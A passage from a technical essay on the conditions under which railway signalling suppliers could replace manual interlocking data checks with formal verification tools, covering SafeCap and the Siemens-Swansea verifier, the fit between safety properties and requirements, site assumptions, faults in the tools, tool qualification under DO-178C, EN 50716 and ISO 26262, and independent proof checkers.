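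Another reply is that the usual alternative, certification based on prescribed activities, has a similar weakness. Denney and Pai point out that it leaves the link between those activities and safety implicit. Developers have to show that they did the reviews and tests, but nobody has to argue that these made the product safe. Many existing manual checks are justified this way.

That is a fair criticism of existing practice, but manual checks have decades of results behind them, including failures that people have investigated, and a new tool does not. The objection is a good reason to give little weight to a case that only the tool's developers have written and reviewed, especially on premises 4 and 5, where outsiders are most likely to see what the developers missed. It is not a reason to keep every manual check forever.

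### When to return the tool to advisory use

A safety case that is valid when a supplier drops a check can become invalid later. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* lists changing regulations, new safety evidence and a changing design as challenges that can arise throughout a system's life. Engineers need to assess how each one affects the original argument. When a tool has replaced a manual check, they should also agree in advance which events will require bringing the check back, because a supplier whose project is running late will be reluctant to admit that it needs the checker again.

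If the tool is confirmed to have missed an error within its scope, people should resume the manual check at once for every property the same fault could affect. A new version of the tool should stay advisory until it has passed the tests that supported the old one. The same applies when the supplier starts using a new type of interlocking or a new way of writing data, since the tool may misinterpret either. If a signalling standard changes, people should check the affected clauses by hand until someone has written the new properties and traced them to the standard.

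Some of these returns to manual checking can be limited. With the scope tags that Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2025) use, a supplier could stop relying on automated verification for one group of properties and keep using it for the rest. At a single site, an unfinished proof should be enough reason for a person to check the item concerned. In one project in the 2023 paper, SafeCap abandoned 108 of 12,172 proofs because they ran too long or branched too much. SafeCap reports these like any other failed proof, but it has not shown that the data they cover is safe.

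Going back to manual checks on future projects does not find errors at sites already in service. If a supplier discovers a missed error after commissioning ten stations with fewer checks, it has to find out which of the ten depended on the faulty result and examine them again, perhaps restricting trains in the meantime. It needs a record of the tool version, the properties and the accepted exceptions for each station, and people who can still check the data by hand. If the experienced checkers have left or spent years on other work, the supplier may be unable to restore the check.

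## What a proof covers, and whether its properties match the requirements

A supplier that drops a manual check because a tool has proved the same thing needs to know exactly what the tool proved and under what conditions. Both depend on how the proof works, and a small example shows most of it.

### A proof about three variables

A verification tool models an interlocking as a state machine. The state is the set of values in the interlocking's memory at one moment, such as which routes are locked and which way each set of points lies. In every cycle, the interlocking's program reads its inputs and uses them and the current state to compute the next state. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from start-up. A safety property holds if it is true in every reachable state.

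James, Moller and Roggenbach, in *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, use an example with three variables, x, y and z, each of which is either true or false. At start-up, x and y are true and z can be either. In each cycle the program then updates them as follows:

- x becomes true if x was false and y was true, and otherwise becomes false.
- y keeps its value.
- z takes a value that depends on y and on an outside input.

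The property to prove is "x or y is true". It obviously holds, because y starts true and never changes.

A proof by induction nevertheless fails. The tool has to show that if the property is true before a cycle, it is still true afterwards. The property is true in the state where x is true and y is false, but in the next cycle x becomes false and y stays false, making the property false. The program can never reach that state, because y is never false. But the induction step covers every state that satisfies the property, whether or not the program can reach it, so the tool raises a false alarm.

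The remedy is to rule out the troublesome state by adding an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state. James and colleagues add "x is never true while y is false". Together with "x or y is true", this leaves only states in which y is true. Since y keeps its value, the property is still true after the next cycle, and the proof succeeds. The added invariant needs its own proof, which is easy here. It is true at start-up, and each cycle keeps it true, because y stays true if it is already true, and x becomes false if y is false.

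James and colleagues also check a false property, "y and z are both true", using bounded model checking, which tries every sequence of inputs up to a fixed number of cycles. The tool finds a violation after one cycle and shows the engineer how it came about. When bounded model checking finds no violation, it has proved the property only for that number of cycles, unless they were enough to reach every state.

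Real interlockings need extra invariants for the same reason. When several sub-routes (sections of a route that the interlocking locks and releases separately) lock the same points, British SSI data may test only whether the last one is free. A tool can prove that all of them are free with the added invariant that the earlier ones are free whenever the last one is. This invariant holds because the interlocking locks the sub-routes together and releases them in order behind the train. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) describes the same difficulty in a program meant for any station. The proof that two routes sharing a track are never active together succeeded only with a stronger invariant that implied this property.

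### How SafeCap checks a station

Iliasov and colleagues describe four stages in how SafeCap, the product they develop, works. First, an engineer enters the scheme plan (the drawing of the station's tracks and signals), and the tool turns it into a mathematical model. Next, the tool follows every path through the site data, using symbols in place of actual values, and breaks the program into thousands of simple state changes. It then combines each property with each state change into a statement to prove. Finally, it reports every statement it could not prove, with the relevant lines of data and part of the plan.

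One of its properties is that the program commands points to a new position only after confirming that every track section over them is clear. A state change that moves no points satisfies this automatically, so most of the individual proofs for such a property are short.

The developers give figures for three projects, each checked against 55 properties on a computer with 16 processor cores:

| Interlocking | Routes | Signals | State changes | Time (seconds) | Peak memory |
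|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 83 | 11,078 | 37 | 42 GB |
| Y | 64 | 92 | 4,462 | 3 | 4 GB |
| Z | 190 | 84 | 112,560 | 265 | 67 GB |

For Z, 55 properties and 112,560 state changes give about 6.2 million combinations, and the tool dealt with them in under five minutes. The size of a station is a poor guide to the time needed. Y has more signals than X but took less than a tenth of the time. The developers found that the amount of branching in the program matters more than the station's size.

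Running the tool is only a small part of the work. In an early description of the tool, SYSTRA said the whole process took a couple of days, including manual configuration and a written commentary on the results.

In two years the developers checked 26 interlockings, six as trials and 20 on live projects. They sort the tool's reports into four kinds. Some are straightforward errors. Others are vulnerabilities, where the data is safe only because of conditions elsewhere that a later change could remove. Some are deliberate exceptions, for example to let one train couple to another, and the rest are false alarms. A railway expert classifies each report. A supplier could not drop this manual check, because an error that the expert wrongly classifies as a deliberate exception goes into service just as if the tool had missed it.

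Iliasov and colleagues also report that fewer than one in 10,000 provable statements go unproved. That is a good result for false alarms, but it does not show how many errors the verification missed. Estimating that would require figures for what testers and checkers later found in the 20 live projects, which the developers do not give.

### Properties that a tool cannot decide

Siemens Mobility, a signalling supplier, and Swansea University developed a verifier for interlocking programs written in Ladder Logic, a graphical language in which each "rung" computes one true-or-false value. James and colleagues, who helped create the verifier, report that it covers about 350 safety principles and has checked about ten interlockings, with up to 12,000 rungs and 75,000 variables. Checking one interlocking takes about two hours. The verifier found mistakes that Siemens believes testing could not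 have detected.

The verifier tries induction first and, if that fails, bounded model checking. If bounded model checking finds no violation, the property is undecided. It may be true but need an extra invariant to prove it, or it may fail after more cycles than the verifier checked. James and colleagues put 35–40% of properties in this group, depending on the interlocking.

Bryant (2023), in *Exploring the IC3 Algorithm to Improve the Siemens-Swansea Ladder Logic Verification Tool*, a master's thesis from Swansea, reports that each general rule becomes between one and 30 separate tasks when applied to a particular station, and that a typical program has about 7,000 tasks. If the tool leaves 35–40% of those undecided, engineers have to examine 2,450 to 2,800 tasks during testing.

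A supplier has to keep the manual check for every property the tool leaves undecided. Siemens suggested a limit of 100 cycles for bounded model checking, and a search that finds no violation in 100 cycles is useful, but it is closer to a large set of tests than to a proof. Since the undecided properties differ between interlockings, the supplier cannot decide in advance which checks to drop, and it needs testers available until the tool has finished.

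Bryant reports that Siemens hoped the verifier would cut testing from about 500 hours to 100, in projects that take about 2,000 hours in total. Engineers would still run all the standard tests, but only once, on a program the verifier had already found to be correct.

### A later method and its disagreements

Bryant tried to settle the undecided properties with IC3, an algorithm that constructs the extra invariants itself. It looks for states that could lead to a violation and, if the program cannot reach them, adds conditions that rule them out. Bryant ran two versions of IC3 on 2,628 tasks from three Siemens interlockings. Both versions found all 1,006 previously undecided tasks safe, one averaging 0.69 seconds per task and the other 0.03 seconds. James and colleagues cite this work as showing that IC3 can decide all the properties.

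The thesis also contains a strong reason to doubt those verdicts. Bryant ran IC3 on the other 1,622 tasks, which the older verifier had already decided, and the two verifiers' results differed on 357 (22%). In 327 of these, the older verifier had found a sequence of steps leading to a violation, but IC3 reported the property as safe. The thesis reports a success rate of 86.5% for IC3, which appears to count all 1,006 undecided tasks as successes.

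The figures for each interlocking are more worrying. On one of the three, both methods reported a violation in all 636 tasks, which seems more likely to come from a problem with the set-up than from the interlocking itself. On the other two, which produced all the undecided tasks, IC3 agreed with only about 40 of the violations the older verifier had found and contradicted 327. If the older verifier was right about most of those 327, the 1,006 "safe" verdicts are very weak evidence of safety.

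Bryant did not establish which method was wrong, but thought the most likely cause was a small error in the program that translated Ladder Logic into IC3's input format. Another possibility was that some violations depended on assumptions about neighbouring interlockings. To find out, one could print the invariants that IC3 constructs and check them with the older verifier, since an invariant is much easier to check than to find, as in the three-variable example. Bryant left this for future work, and until someone does it, a supplier should treat the 1,006 properties as undecided.

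### From a written rule to a formula

A correct proof is useful only if the property it proves means the same as the signalling rule. Taylor and colleagues describe how the SafeCap team writes a rule in three versions. A signalling engineer writes it in ordinary English, then rewrites it in restricted English with fixed templates, such as "for every ... it holds that ...". Someone then translates the second version by hand into a formula. The second version is meant to remove ambiguity while signalling engineers can still read the text.

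In one of their examples, the ordinary English version requires all of a route's sub-routes to be locked when the interlocking sets the route. The restricted English version requires this only for routes that end at a controlled signal or a shunting signal. This may be sound, because the team splits some principles into several properties and at that stage had 29 properties for 21 principles. But the reviewer has to confirm that another property covers the remaining routes. Someone who compared only the restricted English with the formula would find that they matched and wouldn't notice that those routes might not be covered.

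A formula can also be stricter than the sentence it came from. *Verification of solid state interlocking programs*, an earlier Swansea paper by James, Lawrence and colleagues, uses a pedestrian crossing as an example. Its formula is meant to prevent the traffic and pedestrian lights from showing green together. It does, but it also requires one of the two to be green at all times, so a crossing that briefly held everyone at red would fail the check. Such a mismatch causes false alarms, which engineers will eventually investigate. If the formula is weaker than the rule, the tool reports nothing and the mismatch can remain for years.

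Trying to reduce false alarms can weaken a property in this way. The SafeCap developers refine their properties to suit how engineers write SSI data, sometimes by excluding cases that another property covers. Iliasov and colleagues also say that a formal methods expert sometimes has to adjust the properties for a particular project. A reviewer's approval of the standard set does not cover these adjustments, so a supplier that has dropped a manual check would need a new review of each one.

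The reviewer should understand signalling and should not have written the formula. SafeCap's reviewer comes from the development team. Siemens developers wrote software that displays each formula as a readable web page, so that people who did not write it can check it. Writing the safety requirements can take several attempts. The trade magazine Rail Engineer reported that Siemens and the verification company Prover went through several versions in a trial for the line between Shrewsbury and Crewe. Once everything was set up, the software took less than 40 minutes to generate the interlocking program and test cases, verify the program and simulate it.

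### The layout is part of the specification

Engineers usually write a rule once for all stations and then apply it to each track plan. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, describes a proof as combining a model of the interlocking, a model of the railway around it, and the requirement. The tool looks for a situation that the models allow but the requirement forbids. If there is none, it has proved the requirement.

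The railway model defines, among other things, which pieces of track belong to which route. In Eriksson's example, the route from signal 21 to signal 31 consists of a set of points and a section called track 1, and the model defines a route as unoccupied when all of it is free of trains. Suppose an engineer left track 1 out of the route's definition. A signalling expert could still approve the requirement, because its wording would be correct. But if the interlocking also failed to check track 1 before turning the signal green, the tool would not report the error, even though a train might be standing there.

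So someone has to check the definitions for every station, not just review the general rule once. If the supplier produces the definitions from the same electronic plan it used for the site data, a mistake in the plan will affect both, and the tool will not detect it because the two still agree.

### Proofs that establish nothing

A property of the form "if A, then B" is true if A never happens, so a tool can prove it without showing anything about B. For example, suppose someone misspells the signal's name in the property "if this signal is green, the track ahead is clear". If the tool treats the unknown signal as always red, the proof will succeed whatever the interlocking does.

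Something like this may have happened in the Siemens tests. The 357 disagreements included 30 properties that the older verifier had proved and IC3 had not. Of these, 21 named a variable that the interlocking program did not contain. Bryant could not tell how the older verifier handled such variables, and pointed out that this reduced trust in its results. Comparing the variable names in the properties with those in the program before each run would catch these cases.

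Even without a misspelling, a property can constrain nothing if it depends on a condition that can never occur. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), which describes a verification tool for Ladder Logic programs in general industry, includes a check for such properties. For each property, the check identifies which conditions must be able to occur and uses the model checker to test whether they can. In one case, a property guarded against a fault state that the program could never enter. In another, the program was supposed to alternate between two pumps but never ran the second, so the empty proof was a sign of a real defect. The check did not cover 144 other properties because of their form.

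Eriksson's method, developed mainly to help engineers understand failed proofs, might also help here. It picks out the facts that best explain why a formula is true or false. If it explained a successful proof by listing only signals that are not green, the engineer would know that the proof had never tested the condition on the track.

### Proving the rules instead of the absence of collisions

These faults all concern properties that someone has written, but a missing property is harder to notice. Bryant describes finding a complete set of properties that guarantees safety as an open research problem. One possible alternative is to prove directly that trains never collide or derail.

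Busard and colleagues did something close to this at Namêche. They added two simulated trains to their model and had the tool check that neither train derailed and that the fronts of the two trains were never in the same place. A second group of properties, about individual routes and points, helped them find the data error responsible for a failure. If the second group omits a signalling rule and the trains can meet as a result, checking the first group can still reveal the danger.

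However, such a proof needs assumptions about the trains, like the assumption at Namêche that they always obey signals. A more realistic model would have to include how far ahead a driver can see each signal and how quickly different trains can brake. It would also have to allow trains to share a platform, as railways do, so "no two trains in the same place" has to be worded carefully. Signalling rules already account for many of these things, for example by requiring overlaps.

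This is why SafeCap checks conformity to the rules, which is more practical for a large station. However, this check can never show that a rule is missing. Engineers could combine the two approaches by using a collision model of a few small stations to test whether the list of rules is complete, then using the rules to check large ones. Namêche had only 14 routes, compared with 190 at SafeCap's station Z. A small model would not reveal rules that matter only in complicated layouts, so experienced signalling engineers would still have to review the list.

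### Conditions that the site has to meet

SafeCap checks only how an SSI interlocking computes its response. It relies on the safety case for the interlocking's hardware and on correct wiring at the site to ensure that inputs are read and commands are sent correctly.

Suppose an installer swaps the wires from two track sections. The program checks that the correct section is clear before it moves the points, but the signal it reads comes from the other section. The points can then move under a train, even though every proof remains valid. To find this mistake, a tester has to make each section appear occupied in turn and check which one the interlocking registers. A supplier might be able to drop some tests of the program's logic, but it would have to keep this one.

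A proof can also depend on assumptions about neighbouring interlockings. In its 2019 trials, SafeCap reported that one interlocking set and cancelled routes at a neighbour's request without checking anything itself. Taylor and colleagues explain that this is safe if the neighbour has already made the checks, which someone can confirm only by studying the data on both sides. Siemens' developers had the same problem and documented each assumption about a neighbour. Their tool lets engineers run a proof with or without the assumption. If a property holds only with the assumption, the assumption should become a requirement on the neighbouring interlocking, with a named person responsible for it.

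Some assumptions concern equipment. The Siemens verifier can ignore "fleeting outputs", commands that change for only a single cycle, because they are too brief for anyone to observe on the railway. James and colleagues recommend using this option only after studying the reported violation carefully. It would also be sensible to record which equipment the decision depends on, since a replacement might respond faster.

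Extra invariants add further assumptions to a proof. In the earlier Swansea paper, James and colleagues checked 109 safety conditions on a small interlocking from the London Underground. The tool proved 54 of them and raised false alarms on the other 55, which the team removed by adding about 100 invariants.

An invariant can be mathematical, meaning that it follows from the program, or physical, meaning that it is supposed to follow from the equipment. One physical invariant is that a three-way switch cannot be in two positions at once. But wet leaves could fall on the switch and connect two of its contacts, and the interlocking would then receive the inputs that the proof had ruled out. A tool can check a mathematical invariant, as in the three-variable example, but an engineer who knows the equipment has to decide whether a physical one is safe to rely on.

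Software can also suggest invariants. In *Improving Railway Safety*, Lloyd-Roberts, James and colleagues trained software agents to drive an interlocking program through as many states as possible, then looked for relationships between variables that held in every state the agents visited. Such a relationship is a true invariant if the agents visited every reachable state; otherwise, the researchers call it a "believed" invariant. This is a good way to find candidates, but adding a believed invariant without proving it could hide a real error along with the false alarms.

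### Finding errors in specifications and assumptions

The best-known study of this problem, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), comes from outside the railways. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues used code review and testing to find 16 bugs in three systems that researchers had formally verified. The bugs came from false assumptions that the verified parts relied on, mostly where those parts met unverified code. The team then wrote a testing toolkit aimed at these places, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. These were research systems that run across several computers, so we can infer little from these numbers about how often interlocking proofs go wrong. But the study shows that people can find such errors with ordinary methods if they know where to look.

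One way to look for errors in properties is to have two people translate the same clause separately. A tool can then find a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. For the pedestrian crossing, it would find the moment when every light is red, and an engineer could say whether the rule allows it. This takes more work, and it will not help if both people misread an ambiguous clause in the same way. Bryant's comparison of two verifiers was meant to test IC3, but it similarly revealed the 21 properties with missing variables.

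Another way is to plant errors in the site data and see whether any property fails. In 2019 the SafeCap team planted twelve errors aimed at a range of rules, including those on the locking of points and on conflicting routes. The tool covered 21 principles at the time, so unless some of the errors broke more than one rule, at least nine principles had no planted error. Removing each safety condition from the data in turn would be more thorough. If the tool's report stays the same, either the condition was redundant or no property covers it, and an engineer would have to find out which.

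These planted errors are also worth keeping for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), which Iliasov and colleagues include in their method for developing properties. If someone narrows a property to remove a false alarm and the tool then stops finding an error it used to find, the property has become too narrow.

Engineers can turn each of a proof's assumptions into a check that runs during simulation and stops the run if the assumption is false. Suppose a proof assumes that a neighbouring interlocking never requests an occupied route. If a simulation of both interlockings produces such a request, the proof no longer supports dropping any check that depended on it. The states that Lloyd-Roberts and colleagues' agents collect could serve the same purpose, since one state that contradicts a believed invariant is enough to disprove it. A simulator includes physical conditions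 such as wet leaves on a switch only if someone thinks to add them, so it would be better to check physical assumptions against data recorded from the equipment in service.

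## Whether the tool itself can miss an error

A fault in the tool can hide an error in the data even if the supplier has chosen the right properties to check and every assumption holds on site. Evidence against such faults supports premise 4, that the tool does not miss violations within its scope. How much evidence a supplier needs depends on the industry's standard and, in some industries, on what the tool's results will replace.

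### Where an error can get lost

Suppose a station's data lets a set of points move when only one of the two track sections over them is clear, although both should be. To catch this error, a tool has to read the data, translate it into a model, generate the statements to prove, try to prove them and report the failures. A fault at any of these steps could make the tool miss the error.

The tool might misread the file. If an unusual character in a comment makes it skip to the next blank line, it may skip the faulty command too. It would then find nothing wrong, because the program it checks never moves the points.

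The tool might read a command correctly but translate "or" as "and". If the real program requires only one of two sections to be clear, the model then requires both, so the tool proves the property for a program that is safer than the real one. Another kind of translation fault makes the model contradictory, for instance by requiring one signal to be red and green at once. No state satisfies such a model, so no state can violate a property, and the tool proves every property. Developers can expose this fault by having the prover check whether the model allows any state change.

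When the tool generates the statements to prove, it might save time by skipping state changes that do not name the points. If the data moves the points through a shared subroutine, the tool then never generates the statement that would have failed. SafeCap reports every failed proof as an error, but that safeguard does not help here because no proof fails. Developers can catch many such omissions by calculating how many statements the tool should generate and comparing that with the number it actually generates.

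Many tools prove the statements with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetical formulas. The tool gives the solver the model and the opposite of the property. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists. But a faulty shortcut in the solver could make it miss the one combination of values in which the points move under a train.

The report can also omit the error. Suppose an engineer accepted a deliberate exception at these points last year and set the tool to hide it. If the tool identifies exceptions by the name of the points rather than by the line of data, it will also hide the new violation.

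Faults that cause false alarms are easier to find than faults that cause missed errors. Mebsout and Tinelli point out in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* that when a model checker finds a violation, it produces a sequence of steps leading to it, which an engineer can follow. Most model checkers produce nothing comparable when they find that a property holds.

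### Evidence that provers go wrong

Tinelli (2015) writes in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* that formal tools are complex and therefore error-prone, and that they often rely on other formal tools from outside suppliers. A railway verifier built on another supplier's solver can therefore miss an error because of a fault in that solver.

Researchers often look for solver faults by fuzzing. A program generates many random formulas, or alters formulas with known answers, and checks whether solvers crash, disagree or answer wrongly. Fuzzing has exposed wrong answers in mature solvers such as Z3 and CVC4, and faults in Frama-C, an analyser for C programs. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is the dangerous answer, because the tool would report it as a proof. Because fuzzing deliberately uses strange formulas, it shows that such faults exist but gives little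 evidence of how often one would affect an interlocking.

Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, rely on a small core of code, but they still have faults. The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, publish a list of critical bugs, including some that could let a user prove a false statement. An honest author is unlikely to trigger one by accident, but a language model that tries thousands of proofs might.

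The best railway evidence on whether the tool can miss an error is a case in which two verifiers disagreed and Bryant suspected a translation error. If that was the cause, even a perfect solver would have given the same wrong verdicts.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the original process did (Cofer, 2015, *Are You Qualified For This Position?*). A tool used only for advice needs no qualification, because the project still carries out every required review and test.

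For other tools, DO-178C has three criteria, which combine with the software level to give a tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence for each. Rapita Systems gives the full scheme:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
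| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and its results justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error, but only automates its own activity | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the example of a tool that checks whether source code follows the coding standard. If the developer claims certification credit only for that objective, criterion 3 applies. If a tool instead proves that the code never divides by zero, and the developer uses this result to skip some tests of the finished program, the claim goes beyond what the tool checked, so criterion 2 applies. Pothon compares this kind of claim to removing one of the successive verification "filters" that DO-178C requires.

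The same distinction would be useful for interlockings. A supplier that replaces a manual check of the points data with a tool is automating only that check. If the supplier also cancels the simulator tests on those points because the proof succeeded, it is relying on the tool for more than that check.

At TQL-5, the tool's user provides the evidence by writing down what the tool has to do and testing that it does so. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description. Developers may also have to qualify some of their own tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that a test program needs qualification at TQL-5 if it could miss a fault in a TQL-4 tool and nobody verifies its output. Tools used to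 build or test a TQL-5 tool need no qualification.

Pothon notes that an aircraft project can still qualify a tool at TQL-5 if the tool's developer cannot supply the evidence for TQL-4. The project can then claim credit only for the objectives that apply to the data the tool verifies, so it has to keep the other tests. This sensibly limits reliance on the tool to what the evidence supports. The scheme is weaker for less critical software, since at levels C and D a project can use a tool to justify cutting other work without providing any more evidence about the tool.

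### Railways, cars and general industry

The current European standard for railway software is CENELEC's *EN 50716 Railway Applications* (2023), which replaces EN 50128. The Austrian edition, OVE's *EN 50716 Bahnanwendungen* (2024), allows projects to use the older standard only until 30 October 2026.

SafeCap is planned as a T2 tool, the middle of three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for documents, cannot affect the software. A T2 tool can miss an error but cannot introduce one, while a T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce one. For a T2 tool, the supplier must justify choosing the tool, identify how its output could be wrong and say how it will avoid or handle those failures. The tool needs a specification or manual, and the supplier may use only versions that it has justified. A T3 tool also needs evidence that its output is correct or that something would detect a failure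 in it. The supplier may use the same kinds of evidence for a T2 tool if the justification shows a need for them.

These duties are the same from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and do not depend on how many other checks remain, so a prover is in class T2 whether it is advisory or the only check left. A separate passage of the standard covers tools that take over a manual operation. The supplier can check the tool's output through the same steps it would apply to a person's work. It can replace those steps with other methods if it argues that the output is still trustworthy and the change does not lower the software's integrity level. The standard therefore allows replacement but does not specify how strong the argument must be. A draft amendment, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), will add guidance on AI and machine learning without changing the technical requirements.

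Under the automotive standard, ISO 26262, a tool's rating depends more directly on the surrounding checks. The anonymous notes *Tools, Integration, and ISO 26262 Ecosystem* explain how the standard sets a tool confidence level (TCL) from the tool's possible impact on safety and the chance that something would detect its error. A tool with no impact on safety is always at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A tool that could miss a dangerous error is also at TCL1 if something else would almost certainly catch that error, but it rises to TCL2 or TCL3 as detection becomes less likely. If a carmaker removes a later review, a tool can therefore move from TCL1 to TCL3 even though its code has not changed.

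The automotive levels are numbered in the opposite direction from aviation's, and the two scales are not equivalent. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, offers evidence produced for TQL-5, the lowest aviation level, to support TCL3, the highest automotive one. A supplier that moves a tool between industries should therefore compare the evidence rather than the level numbers. The published edition of the relevant part of the ISO standard dates from 2018, and ISO opened the ballot on a draft replacement on 14 October 2026.

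IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, uses the same T1 to T3 classes as the railways. Its third edition will put more emphasis on tools. The draft of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a mandatory annex on confidence in support tools, which includes classifying a tool in the context of its use. The final text of that part reached IEC in June 2026. Voting on the hardware part closed on 13 November 2026, but the published edition of both parts was still the 2010 one.

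### Building the tool well and testing it

Engineers can gain confidence in a tool by developing it much as they develop safety-critical software, with written requirements, reviews and tests at every stage. Cofer observed in 2015 that qualification at TQL-1 to TQL-4 was still difficult, because a tool at these levels has to meet essentially the same objectives as the software it is used on.

Developers could go further and prove the tool itself correct. Mebsout and Tinelli cite a model checker for finite systems that researchers fully verified in the proof assistant Isabelle, but they consider the effort enormous for most modern model checkers. Any later change to the tool also means redoing some of the proofs. A supplier could end up using an old version because verifying the new one would take too much work.

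Testing the tool on data with known errors takes less work and exercises every step, from reading the file to printing the report. If a supplier uses such tests as evidence under EN 50716, it must record the functions tested, the test cases, the manual version, and any differences between expected and actual results.

However, the tests are only a sample. If a tool misses a fraction *m* of the errors within its scope, the chance that it finds all of *n* randomly chosen errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. In a trial like SafeCap's, with twelve planted errors, a tool that missed 22% of errors would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. To support the 99% detection rate in the earlier 100-error example with 95% confidence, a supplier would need to show that the tool found about 300 errors without a miss, and those errors would have to be representative of real mistakes.

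EN 50716 also accepts a history of successful use, backed by records of projects, versions and anomalies. For a verification tool, even sixty projects without a reported miss are good evidence only if somebody checked the data again for missed errors.

### Comparing two tools

A second tool can reveal faults that testing does not. EN 50716 describes several ways to use one. Engineers can do the same job with two different tools and compare the results. They can use a second tool to regenerate the first tool's input from its output. Or they can use a tool built on different principles to check the output against a set of rules.

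This kind of comparison is useful for checking translation, because a prover cannot check whether its model matches the original program. Mebsout and Tinelli demonstrated it with Kind 2, a model checker for programs written in Lustre, a language for control systems. They took a second translation from JKind, which a different team had written in a different programming language. They combined the two models, gave both the same inputs, and had Kind 2 try to prove that the safety property always had the same truth value in both.

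This condition is weaker than requiring the two models to agree on every output, but it is enough for this property. In the points example, one translator might write "and" where the other correctly wrote "or". When only one section was clear, the first model would keep the points still and the second would move them. The property would be true in one model and false in the other, so the comparison would fail.

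Agreement does not prove that either translation is right, because both teams may have misunderstood the same sentence in the language manual. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore list the absence of identical defects among their method's assumptions.

Mebsout and Tinelli report that Prover and Systerel, two suppliers of railway verification tools, use the same technique of comparing independent translations. According to Railway Technology, Prover's sign-off tool, Prover Certifier, produces evidence for SIL 4 under EN 50128 and minimises the need for testing and code review. That is a supplier's promotional claim, and an assessor cannot use it to decide which tests a project could safely drop.

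Aviation has been more hesitant about letting two tools replace one qualified tool. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as a possible alternative to ordinary qualification. Pothon recounts that a user group for the aviation software standards tried to write a paper on the idea but withdrew it because agreement was hard to reach. Cofer asked whether either of two tools that check each other's results would need qualification, and answered "probably".

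### Checking the proof instead of trusting the prover

Like SafeCap, some other tools write out their proofs for a separate program to check. That program can be small because it only has to work through a series of simple steps, without the long search needed to find a proof. The check works the same way whether a solver or a language model found the proof.

Kind 2 first produces a certificate consisting of a number *k* and an invariant. An SMT solver checks that the invariant implies the safety property, holds in the first *k* states, and holds in the next state whenever it holds in *k* states in a row. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary induction. The solver might be wrong too, so it writes out proofs, which Kind 2 combines into one for a final checker. That checker has about 5,300 lines of code, plus 444 lines of proof rules, so people can review it far more thoroughly than they can review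 a model checker or a solver.

Mebsout and Tinelli tried this on problems that Kind 2 could solve within five minutes. They produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of the problems, and for about 60% they could also check the comparison of the two translations. The whole process took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone. Most failures came from the limited ability of the solver, CVC4, to write out proofs. A supplier would have to keep the manual check for any property without a proof, although a failure to produce a proof is not a missed error.

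The proofs also had gaps, because where CVC4 could not yet write out a step, it inserted a rule called "trust", which allows any statement to follow. A proof that uses this rule can pass the checker and still be wrong. The authors called this a temporary limitation, but Kind 2's current documentation, *Proof Certificates*, states that proofs contain such gaps by default. An optional setting makes the gaps smaller but does not remove them, and it may increase their number. It also makes the proofs much larger and slower.

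The documentation also shows how a report can mislead. When the checker accepts both the proof of the property and the proof about the translation, it prints "success" three times. If the user produced only the proof of the property, it prints "success" once. Both runs end with exit code 0, which indicates no error. A script that reads only the exit code would not detect that the translation was never checked.

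### A proof checker for railway interlockings

Swansea University and Siemens have built a checker for the Ladder Logic verifier. Bryant, Setzer and colleagues describe it in *Applying Verified Z3 Proof Checking to Ladder Logic Verification of Railway Interlockings*. The checker tests proofs from Z3, the solver that the verifier uses. In most steps of these proofs, Z3 derives a new fact from earlier ones. To check such a step, the checker assumes the new fact is false and follows the immediate consequences until they contradict each other.

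For example, the three facts "*a* or *b*", "*b* or not *a*", and "not *b*" cannot all be true. If *b* is false, the first fact requires *a* to be true, but the second requires *a* to be false. In a real proof, the facts describe the interlocking and the opposite of the safety property, so a contradiction means that no violation is possible.

The team proved in Rocq that the part of the checker that handles these steps never accepts an incorrect step, and generated the working program from the verified version. They then tried the checker on 19 proofs for an industrial interlocking with 75,000 variables, and all of them passed. The six proofs by induction took an average of 2 minutes 50 seconds to check. The 13 from bounded model checking took an average of almost 7 hours 50 minutes, because they contained over 500,000 steps, compared with about 29,000 for the inductive proofs. The shorter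 time matters more, since inductive proofs are usually the ones that could justify dropping a manual check.

Some steps are still outside the verified part. Z3 also rewrites formulas into simpler ones, and the working program accepts these steps without fully checking them. The team has written and verified a checker for them in another proof assistant, Agda, but has not yet integrated it. Verifying the translation from Ladder Logic into Z3's input remains a long-term goal. Until then, the working program can check that a conclusion follows from the assumptions in Z3's log, but not that those assumptions describe the interlocking correctly.

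The proposed process keeps industrial testing, which an interlocking reaches only after both the verifier and the proof checker have passed it. The team offers the checker to support certification at SIL 4 and does not claim that it can replace the tests.

### Trial qualifications for aviation

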